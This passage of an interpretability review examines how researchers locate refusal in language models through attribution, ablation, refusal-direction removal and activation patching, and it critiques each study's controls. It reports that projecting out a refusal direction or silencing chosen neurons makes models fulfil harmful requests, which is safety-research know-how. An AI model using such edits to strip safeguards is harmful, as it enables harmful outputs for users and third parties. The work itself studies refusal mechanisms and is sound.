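This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. In the earlier example, two gates each add 4 to a refusal margin $G$ that starts at −2, so $G$ is 6 with both gates on. If the score $Y$ is the probability of refusal, $1/(1+e^{-G})$, it is then 0.998. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that removing one gate will lower $Y$ by 0.01. Removing one gate actually lowers it by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 0.88. If $Y$ is the margin itself, the estimate is exact.

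Integrated gradients deals with this flatness by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual activation. In the example, it would give each gate 0.44, half of the joint effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total roughly constant. The scores from both methods depend on which output the researcher chose. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that attribution patching favoured features tied to a single output token, so the paper considered only features close to the refusal direction. Gradient scores can also miss neurons that control refusal.

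### An audit of seven scores

A 2026 audit directly tested whether such scores identify rows that matter. The auditors scored the weight rows of five language models in seven ways: integrated gradients, relevance propagation, the average of those two methods' ranks, weight size, weight size combined with input activity, mean activation (a row's average absolute output), and random numbers.

For each ranking, they set the 30% of rows with the lowest scores to zero and measured perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then restored the model and did the same with the 30% that scored highest. A good ranking should do little damage in the first case and a lot in the second. The validity gap is the difference:

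$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{PPL}(\text{top rows zeroed}) - \mathrm{PPL}(\text{bottom rows zeroed})$$

Zeroing the lowest-ranked rows in Llama 3.1 8B raised its perplexity from 10.6 to 98 when the rows were ranked by integrated gradients, to 830 with relevance propagation, and to about 140,000 with mean activation. The model therefore depended heavily on rows that were dispensable according to mean activation. Yet the mean activation ranking was extremely stable, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between versions computed from 8 and from 128 text samples, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation. A stable score measures something consistently, but what it measures may be irrelevant.

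The gap formula obscures this result because it subtracts one perplexity from the other. The larger perplexity dominates the difference, and it comes from a model that is already destroyed. On Qwen3 8B, the gap is 311 million for mean activation and 37 million for relevance propagation, even though the perplexity for the bottom rows is about 90 times as high under mean activation. Dividing the two perplexities instead ranks all three attribution methods above the other four scores on every model.

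### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

The auditors then studied refusal in four chat models, using prompts from five domains: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. They targeted the difference between the average logit of refusal openers and that of compliance openers. They looked for rows that pushed this score towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and gave lower priority to rows needed for ordinary text prediction. They zeroed the top-ranked rows and had a classifier label the complete replies.

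Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B refused 49% of the hate prompts and 2% of the legal ones. Editing the rows chosen by attribution raised refusal on hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. Refusal of matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Editing the rows chosen by mean activation instead cut refusal on hate prompts to 12%. These figures are the best from a grid of settings for each case, though neighbouring settings came within about 10 to 20 percentage points.

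An attribution method might succeed merely by picking the right layers. To check this, the auditors used layer-matched controls, which zero the same number of rows in each layer but choose the rows at random. They ran three controls for each domain on Llama 3.1 8B with relevance propagation.

| Domain | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 | +0.540 |
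| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 | +0.662 |
| Adult | 0.498 | 0.043 | +0.455 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 | +0.765 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 | +0.555 |

The chosen rows clearly matter, but the gains over random rows can mislead. On hate prompts, editing random rows pushed refusal below its original 0.49, so the chosen rows improved on the unedited model by about 0.33, not the 0.54 measured against the control. The largest gain, on medical prompts, may be the least informative. The medical and legal edits needed many more rows than the others, and elsewhere in the audit, zeroing a similar share of rows at random left the model unable to predict text. The models in the medical and legal controls probably refused almost nothing because they could hardly produce text. A control isolates the effect better when it leaves the model working. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating random neurons from the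 same layers changed the refusal margin by only 0.2%.

The edits were also less selective than they appeared from perplexity. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusal rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88, so the edited model, like Tsatsos's probes, often reacted to the appearance of harm. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 0.51 by between 0.22 and 0.34, and some of the medical and legal edits lowered it to zero. Random zeroing hurt arithmetic at least as much and added less refusal, which supports the choice of rows. But the loss of around half the model's arithmetic accuracy shows that the edits affected more than its willingness to answer harmful requests.

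### What the refusal edits support

The edits show that zeroing certain rows is sufficient to make these models refuse more. But the auditors chose those rows because they promoted compliance, so the result doesn't show that the rows implement refusal. Entirely different rows may produce refusals in the unedited model. Testing whether those rows are necessary would mean removing them and seeing whether refusal fails. The auditors say that they haven't shown necessity and that their edit is one of many that would work.

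Their own comparison supports the second point. For a given model and domain, only 3% to 6% of the rows that either relevance propagation or integrated gradients ranked in the top 1% were ranked there by both. Yet zeroing the rows chosen by either method raised refusal. The auditors conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" and connect this with evidence for several independent refusal directions. The two gates are redundant in a different sense, because removing either one alone changes nothing, whereas zeroing either set of rows alone changed behaviour. This result shows that a model can be pushed towards refusal in many ways, but it is little evidence that the components that normally produce refusals compensate for one another's removal.

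The auditors also acknowledge that they selected rows using refusal openers and that their classifier is sensitive to the same phrases. An edit that only taught the model to begin with "I must decline" could therefore look like a success. They consider this unlikely because the edits carried over to SorryBench, a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm, where refusal on hate and crime reached 0.76 to 0.98. But this transfer does little to rule out the confound, because using new requests doesn't test whether the replies are real refusals, and zeroing random rows produced SorryBench scores of 0.78 and 0.84 in the same two domains. The auditors propose using a judge that recognises refusals in varied wording, which would address the confound directly.

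## Evidence from removing components

To test whether a component is necessary for refusal, researchers remove (ablate) it and see whether the model stops refusing. The parts of the network that read from the component still receive some value, so ablation always replaces its output with another value, and the choice of that value affects the result.

### What to put in the component's place

Suppose $a(x)$ is a component's activation on prompt $x$, and $x'$ is another prompt drawn at random from a reference set $D$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe three common replacements:

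$$\text{zero: } a(x) \to 0 \qquad \text{mean: } a(x) \to \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')] \qquad \text{resample: } a(x) \to a(x')$$

Zero ablation shows how the model behaves when the component contributes nothing. Mean ablation keeps the component's average contribution and removes only what varies with the prompt, so it shows whether the model needs the component's information about this request. Resample ablation removes the same information but substitutes the component's actual output on another prompt.

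The four-unit model illustrates the difference. Unit H detects harm, and unit G is on for every request and keeps the text fluent. The table shows the model's response to a harmful request under each replacement.

| Unit | Zero | Mean over harmless requests | Mean over harmful requests | Resample, half of the requests harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Complies | Complies | Refuses | Refuses half the time |
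| G | Broken text | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Zero ablation again makes G look essential on a keyword score, but mean ablation shows that G carries no information about whether to refuse. H looks irrelevant if the mean is taken only over harmful requests, because that mean equals the output it replaces. A mean ablation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which requests they averaged over.

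Zero is usually the harshest choice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that a zero can push later components into states they don't normally encounter, even when the removed component is irrelevant to the task. Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may mislead later components about the prompt. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that does the least damage:

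$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x; a),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $f(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from a zero, a mean or a resampled value must come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences that require it to supply the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured for a typical component therefore came from the replacement. The task does not involve refusal, and applying the method to refusal would require care in choosing $D$. If $D$ contains only requests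 that the model refuses, the best constant for H is "on", and H again looks irrelevant.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the residual stream that lies along it. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

In an example where the stream has only two numbers, $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the state on a harmful request is $(5, 5)$. The state's coordinate along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$, so the projection subtracts $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. On a harmless request the state is $(2, -1)$, its coordinate is 0.4, and the projection leaves $(1.76, -1.32)$. The projection therefore moves the harmful state a distance of 7 and the harmless state only 0.4. Both states now have a coordinate of zero along $\hat r$, and their components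 perpendicular to $\hat r$ are unchanged.

Projection is thus zero ablation of a single coordinate, and it works well in this example because harmless requests already have a coordinate near zero. If their coordinate were normally 3, projection would move every request to an unusual value. Setting the coordinate to 3 would then be a better test of whether the model needs the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

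### One site or every layer

Projecting $\hat r$ out of the residual stream at one point removes only what earlier layers have written along it. Suppose early layers add 3 units along $\hat r$ and later layers add 4. Removing the direction between them leaves 4 units at the end, assuming the later layers still add the same amount, while removing it at every layer leaves none. Removal at one point therefore tests whether the output depends on the stream's component along $\hat r$ at that point. To test whether the model can refuse without using the direction at all, it must be removed at every layer, but this can't show where in the network the direction matters.

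Removing a component thought to implement refusal can increase refusals, the opposite of what necessity predicts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, projected the refusal direction out of OLMo-3 7B, an open chat model, at one layer. Refusals of 100 held-out harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and stopped refusing 17, and all 17 of those replies opened with agreement and then redirected the user. Removing any of five random directions at the same layer changed no decision, so the effect was specific to the refusal direction.

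When Reblitz-Richardson instead edited one layer's weights so that it could no longer write the direction, refusal fell from 57.5% to zero. He attributes the difference to the removal method, but the two experiments also used different layers and test set-ups, which may explain part of it. The weight edit had the same effect on Qwen2.5 7B, but on Llama 3.1 8B refusal fell only from 90% to 47.5%.

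### The founding case

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons and ranks (simple components that add up to a weight matrix) that they had identified as critical to safety. This made the model less safe but left it useful for other tasks, which was early evidence that safety can depend on parts of the network that are hardly needed for other tasks.

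Arditi and colleagues then narrowed the target to one direction per model. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks.

They chose the direction by running the erasing and adding tests described earlier on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They also excluded candidates from the final layers, where a direction might simply block the words that open a refusal.

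They then tested the chosen direction on new instructions. To test removal, they projected it out at every layer and token position and gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Refusal rates fell across the models. On Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. By these measures, at least 14 of the 100 replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

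Arditi and colleagues also added the direction at a single layer while giving the models 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. We would expect that reply if the direction made the request seem harmful, and Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction might represent harm.

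Two checks test whether removal simply damaged the model. An edited Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the edit hadn't blocked the words themselves. Accuracy on most general benchmarks fell by less than a percentage point on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where every edited model did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. That is plausible, but it means the edit affected somewhat more than refusal.

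### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Their design supports "necessary" within stated limits. On Llama 3 8B, removing the direction ended at least 94 of the 95 refusals, which puts the probability of necessity at about 0.99 by their keyword score. They always took the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't complicate the figure. They chose the direction by how well it passed this same test, but they avoided circularity by reporting results on new requests, not just the validation set. Because they searched for the direction, the result shows only that at least one such direction can be found in each model. They describe their study as closer to an existence proof than to a careful account of how best to extract the direction.

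Whether a component is necessary can depend on the rest of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues also gave edited models 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Llama 2's system prompt includes safety guidelines. The edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without the system prompt, but to only 4.4% with it. For Qwen models the system prompt made little difference, even when two of them received Llama 2's guidelines. So in Llama 2 the direction was necessary for most safe behaviour without the system prompt, but for very little of it when the prompt was present.

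Adding the direction is sufficient for refusal in the weaker sense, in which the rest of the model keeps running. The strength of the evidence varied. In Llama 3 70B, adding the chosen direction brought the average first-token score on harmless validation prompts to only just above even odds of refusal. Addition alone could also have found a direction that can induce refusal but that the model doesn't normally use to refuse, so the evidence that the direction matters in normal operation comes from removing it.

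Later work undermined the word "single" the most. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 groups of prompts, only some of them about safety. Most pairs of directions had cosines of about 0.4 to 0.6, so they were similar but not identical. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time on the groups unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups suppressed refusal broadly. Different vectors can pass the removal test on different prompts, so passing it doesn't show that a vector is the only refusal direction. Joad and colleagues say that they use these interventions to test whether directions are relevant, "rather than to establish causal mediation".

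Many components can write to a single refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads write the refusal direction in OLMo-3, the top head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Projecting the direction out at every layer removes part of the output of all these heads at once, so the result can't show that any particular head is necessary.

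### Masking neurons across languages

Two studies from 2026 looked for neurons that support refusal in several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues searched the weight rows and columns of attention layers for those whose removal strongly changed the model's internal output on jailbreak prompts but not on ordinary ones. They then silenced these neurons and, as a control, the same number of random neurons. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, using a multilingual set of such requests called MultiJail.

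Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, worked on MLP outputs instead. For each language, they ranked neurons by how much more active they were on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, then kept only the neurons that were in the top 5,000 for every language. This "safety kernel" made up 0.12% to 0.15% of the neurons they analysed. Their random control was matched more strictly, with the same number of neurons as the kernel in each part of the network.

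| Study and model | Unaltered | Random neurons silenced | Chosen neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 22.5% | 52.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 67.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 24.2% | 71.6% |

These effects are large, and broken text can't easily explain them, because a model has to write a usable answer to count as fulfilling a request. The measurements by Weng and colleagues suggest that attention layers carry information about harm to the MLPs that produce the refusal. If so, removing either part can end the refusal, which would explain why attention neurons and MLP neurons both matter so much.

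Zhang and colleagues describe the neurons that a language shares with English as the backbone of its safety. They write that silencing only those shared neurons causes a collapse comparable to silencing the full set, but their figures don't support this. Silencing the shared neurons raised attack success by 6 to 12 percentage points in languages other than English, while silencing the full sets raised it by 26 to 37 points across all languages.

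Averages can also hide a control's large effects in individual languages. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Xie and colleagues silenced random neurons to match their larger sets for individual languages. Average attack success barely changed, from 26.5% to 25.4%, but it rose by about 10 points in Korean and fell by about 20 in Bengali. The fall in Bengali was larger than the 15-point rise from silencing the neurons chosen for that language. The random edit may have damaged the model's Bengali, leaving it less able to answer anything.

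### How hard the control is to beat

Researchers who study directions usually remove random ones as a control, but Arditi and colleagues report no such test. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports one for newer models. Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. In the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, however, removing random directions raised attack success from 0.22 to 0.45, while removing a difference-of-means direction raised it to 0.80. A good part of the effect in that model may therefore come from disturbing the network, whichever direction is removed.

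Removing a random direction is a weak control in larger models. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a vector's coordinate along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length, so removing it would rarely change the model's behavior. The control rules out the possibility that any projection would end refusal, but removing a direction for tone or topic, along which the model's states vary a lot, might also reduce refusal more than removing a random direction does.

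Foo and Lee used a stricter control in their study of audio models, which attach a speech front end to a language model. They fitted each direction on some categories of harm, removed it at one site at a time, and measured the refusal margin on spoken requests from four held-out categories. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at a middle layer lowered the margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to slightly below zero. Holding out each of 13 categories in turn gave a similar drop of 7.53. Restoring each request's original coordinate along the direction recovered 95% of the loss, while a random coordinate recovered none.

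Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. For the stricter test, Foo and Lee split harmless prompts into two groups, fitted a direction to the difference between the groups, and removed it. Such a direction follows real variation between prompts but is unrelated to harm. Over eight splits, the margin changed by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89. Foo and Lee call the result ambiguous under the decision rule they had set in advance.

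The original effect of 7.10 is nearly four times the largest of these changes. But when the direction was refit with naturally worded harmless prompts, its effect was only 1.79, which is within the range of the harmless splits. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that the random control made the direction look much more specific to harm than it was. Foo and Lee therefore call the direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim that it represents harmfulness.

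### What a positive and a null result permit

If removing a component ends refusal, leaves the replies intelligible, and affects refusal much more than a demanding control does, researchers can conclude that the model needed the component to refuse those requests under that form of removal. They can then predict what the same removal will do to similar requests. They still cannot say where the model computes refusal, because the component may only pass on a decision made earlier.

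A component may contribute to refusal even if removing it changes nothing. Another component may compensate, later layers may write the same direction again, or the intervention may have barely affected the rest of the network. Foo and Lee found no change in the margin after removing a direction inside the audio encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni, but only 2% to 3% of the removal carried through the encoder's last steps. They rightly treat this null result as uninformative. A null result is stronger evidence that a component doesn't matter if researchers show that the removal changed what later layers received and that the same procedure affects refusal at another site.

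Removing a direction can stop a model from refusing without making it comply. Reblitz-Richardson computed three candidate directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, and tested the removal of each on held-out refusals from varied categories. Removing the direction computed at the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing the one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing the direction averaged over the reasoning ended 88% of refusals, but only because the model stopped writing coherent text, so a coherence filter excluded those replies.

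Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model, and that its refusal is spread out. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it tested only three of infinitely many directions. It does clearly show that the usual recipe won't find a necessary direction in every chat model. For the direction averaged over the reasoning, the experiment doesn't provide even a null result, because removing that direction left the model unable to write a sentence, so we can't tell whether it would have refused.

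## Evidence from swapping activations between runs

An ablation replaces a component's activity with zero, an average, or a value from a random prompt. Activation patching replaces it with the component's value on one particular other request. If the two requests differ in little besides how harmful they are, any change in refusal has to come from that difference.

### One swap, step by step

Take the earlier request for a letter about a fake parking fine, which the model refuses, and pair it with a request for a letter reminding the neighbour about a real fine, which the model writes. A researcher who wants to know whether gate A contributes to the refusal would do the following:

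1. Run the model on the fake-fine request, save A's activation and record the refusal margin. This is the clean run, meaning the one that shows the behaviour under study.
2. Run the model on the real-fine request and record the margin. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the real-fine request again, overwrite A's activation with the saved value and let the later layers respond. This is the patched run.
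4. Compare the three margins, then repeat the swap for other components.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the swap causes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With the refusal margin $G$ as the score, the effect is

$$E = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

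An effect of 0 means the swap did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it restored the full refusal margin. In the earlier example of two gates that each add 4 to the margin, the clean margin is 6, the corrupted margin is −2, and copying A's activation into the harmless run gives a margin of 2. The effect is $(2+2)/(6+2) = 0.5$.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a swap that merely damages the model can also get a positive score. Suppose the damage made every token equally likely. If the lists of refusal and compliance openers were the same length, the margin would rise from −2 to 0 and the effect would be 0.25, even though the model was no more inclined to refuse. Checking the individual logits would reveal the damage.

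The main advantage of swapping over zero ablation is that it preserves what the two requests share. Unit G, which keeps the text fluent, has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing and nobody would mistake it for part of the refusal mechanism. But the swap transfers everything that differs. The fake-fine request is harmful and also mentions deception, so a component that only detects deception could look like a harm detector. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several alternative prompts for this reason.

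### Restoring and corrupting

The swap above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, copies A's activation from the refusing run into the run that complied. It tests whether A is sufficient to bring refusal back while the rest of the model runs on the harmless request. The reverse swap, which they call noising, copies A's activation from the harmless run into the harmful one to test whether A is necessary for refusal. Noising amounts to a resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement.

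Swapping activations in one direction identifies different components than swapping them in the other. The table shows what happens to gate A in a model that refuses if either gate is on (an OR gate) and in one that refuses only if both are on (an AND gate). Both gates are on in the harmful run and off in the harmless one.

| Arrangement | Restore A in the harmless run | Corrupt A in the harmful run |
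|---|---|---|
| A or B | Refuses | Still refuses, through B |
| A and B | Still complies, because B is off | Complies |

Only restoring reveals A when it is an input to an OR gate, and only corrupting reveals it when it is an input to an AND gate. A paper that reports only one direction can therefore miss half of a mechanism with no sign that anything is missing. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two directions to recover complete gates.

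Whether a component of an AND gate passes the test also depends on which harmless prompt the researcher chooses. Suppose A is on for illegal aims and B is on for requests for practical help, so that the model explains what fraud is but won't assist with it. If the harmless prompt is a remark about the weather, A and B are both off, and restoring A alone does nothing. If the harmless prompt asks for practical help with something legal, B is already on, and restoring A produces a refusal.

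The choice of score can also create an asymmetry. In the same example, restoring A and corrupting it each have an effect of 0.5 on the margin. On the probability of refusal, which is nearly flat at high margins, restoring A has an effect of 0.87 and corrupting it only 0.13. Two components whose effects add would then look like an OR gate. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit differences most.

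It is also easy to read too much into a large effect from restoring a component. A late component's activation in the clean run depends on what earlier layers computed, so restoring it also restores the effects of their work. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the reply begins, would completely restore the first token's refusal margin in any model. That component is sufficient, but the result isn't evidence of where the model decided to refuse. Path patching is more specific because it lets the swapped activation reach only one chosen later component. A researcher could use it to test whether harm detector H affects refusal through gate A, through gate B or directly.

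### Swapping between two models

Researchers usually measure the effect of these swaps on one token, but a safe or unsafe reply contains many. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to whole replies and swapped activations between two versions of a model instead of between two prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on conversations, then gave a copy of each fine-tuned model further preference training towards harmless replies. The training method only rescaled activations in the MLP layers, so it was reasonable to treat a given neuron as the same neuron in both versions.

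To rank the neurons, they had both versions read the same text and measured how differently each neuron responded:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\text{mean over reply tokens of } \big(a_i^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i^{\text{before}}$ and $a_i^{\text{after}}$ are neuron $i$'s activations in the versions before and after preference training. Chen and colleagues then used the earlier version to generate replies to harmful prompts. For each token, they ran the later version on the conversation so far, copied the chosen neurons' activations into the earlier version, and used the earlier version to pick the next token. They added that token to the text given to both versions and repeated the process.

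They settled on the 20,000 top-ranked neurons, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each reply, and Chen and colleagues report that the swap recovered over 90% of the safety gained in preference training. Applying the normalised effect formula to their scores gives a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
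|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailbreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

On BeaverTails, Gemma reaches 90% only if one compares the raw scores (−12.6 after the swap and −13.6 for the safer version) without subtracting the earlier version's score of −8.2. Still, a small share of neurons accounted for most of the improvement, and the swap raised perplexity by at most 0.1, so it did little damage to the models.

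As a control, Chen and colleagues swapped the same number of random neurons in each layer and found no effect. This control is weaker than it sounds because preference training had barely changed most neurons (in Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 had a change score above 0.1), so swapping random ones replaced most activations with nearly identical values. The control shows that the improvement lies in neurons that training altered, but hardly any other result was possible. A better control would swap neurons that had changed just as much for a reason unrelated to safety.

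Another of their experiments comes close to that. They trained separate versions for harmlessness and helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly in both. Copying those neurons' activations from the helpful version into the harmless one made its replies more helpful and less safe in all three models. The reverse swap made replies safer and less helpful. The same neurons therefore affect both qualities, depending on their activations, so the name "safety neurons" overstates how specific they are to safety. The top-ranked neurons also promote tokens that don't suggest safety, including words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets.

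Swapping activations between models can show which training changes are enough to produce the trained behaviour, but it misses anything both versions share. Since models can already tell harmful from harmless requests before chat training, a harm detector that refusal depends on could easily be missing from the 20,000 neurons. The donor model also processes the full harmful prompt at every step, so the copied neurons may only be carrying the result of that processing. Chen and colleagues ran the main experiment only in the restoring direction, so they did not test whether the safer version needs these neurons. They also measured harmfulness rather than refusal.

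### What refusal takes from a request

Patching can also help identify which information about a request a model's refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3 7B to learn whether refusal draws on the model's broader moral understanding. He used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly.

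To represent that understanding, he compared the model's activations on morally loaded and neutral passages and extracted up to 16 directions along which they differed. These directions span what he calls the moral subspace. He then swapped information between the two requests in each pair, just before the reply begins, and measured the shift along the refusal direction. He repeated the swap with only the part of the activation that lay in the first $k$ moral directions. The transfer coefficient compares the two:

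$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift when swapping only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift when swapping everything}}$$

He calculated the same ratio for a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

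Swapping 16 moral directions reproduced about a quarter of the full shift in refusal, while swapping random directions reproduced almost none of it. Reblitz-Richardson therefore estimates that about three-quarters of refusal's causal input lies outside the moral subspace. The 95% interval for the transfer runs from 13% to 41%, which would leave between 59% and 87% outside. In a more direct test on the first 23 pairs, swapping everything except a three-direction version of the moral subspace produced 76% of the full shift, which agrees with the estimate.

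Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm rather than to moral content in general. The evidence that it doesn't respond to moral content in general is better than the evidence that it responds to harm. Swapping a single harm direction transferred 0.33 of the shift, a little more than swapping all 16 moral directions, but left about two-thirds of the shift unexplained. The contrast between refusal and moral judgment is also uncertain. In a direct comparison of how much the moral subspace transferred to each of them, the difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. He estimates that resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs, and relies instead on refusal having levelled off in both the original pairs and the 19 added later.

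All these numbers measure movement along an internal direction, and nobody counted refusals. This matters more than usual in OLMo-3 because removing the refusal direction at one layer made the model refuse more requests. A shift along the direction may therefore not correspond to a shift in behaviour.

Reblitz-Richardson ran the swap at the same depth in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3. In Llama, the moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in judgment, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 in OLMo-3. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw broadly on moral content, and a finding about refusal in one model can fail to hold in another of similar size. The 0.43 for OLMo-3 is also well above the 0.24 from the main experiment, which suggests that the three-quarters estimate depends on the depth of the swap. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but the result was inconclusive because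 there were only 19 pairs.

The Llama experiments also show why the direction of a swap matters. At one later layer, across 36 pairs, copying in harmful content shifted the model towards refusal by 0.142, but removing it had no clear effect (−0.014, interval −0.084 to 0.052). At earlier layers, removing it did reduce the refusal reading. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal is already determined before the later layer. An OR gate would produce the same asymmetry, and the two explanations are similar, because if the refusal signal has already passed onward by another route, removing harmful content from this one won't stop the refusal.

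### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Reblitz-Richardson swapped only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping along a direction can change the output exactly as intended even if the model never uses that direction to produce the behaviour. Swapping a whole component doesn't have this problem.

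Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden numbers and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Here $x$ can represent how harmful a request is, and $y$ how strongly the model tends towards refusal. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output. $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. $h_2$ would strongly affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every input, so it is dormant.

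Let the harmless request have $x = 1$ and the harmful one $x = 5$. The hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, and the outputs are 1 and 5. To swap along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher replaces the state's coordinate along $v$ with that of the source state $h_s$:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Now take $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$, which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The coordinate along $v$ is $5/\sqrt{2}$ for the harmful state and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the harmless state. Multiplying the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, by $v$ gives $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding this to the harmless state gives the patched state $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the harmful request.

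The swap did not change $h_3$, which carries the signal in every ordinary run, yet $v$ looks like a perfect harm direction when judged by its effect. That effect required both of the other units. The disconnected unit differed between the two requests, and the swap transferred that difference to the dormant unit, which then drove the output.

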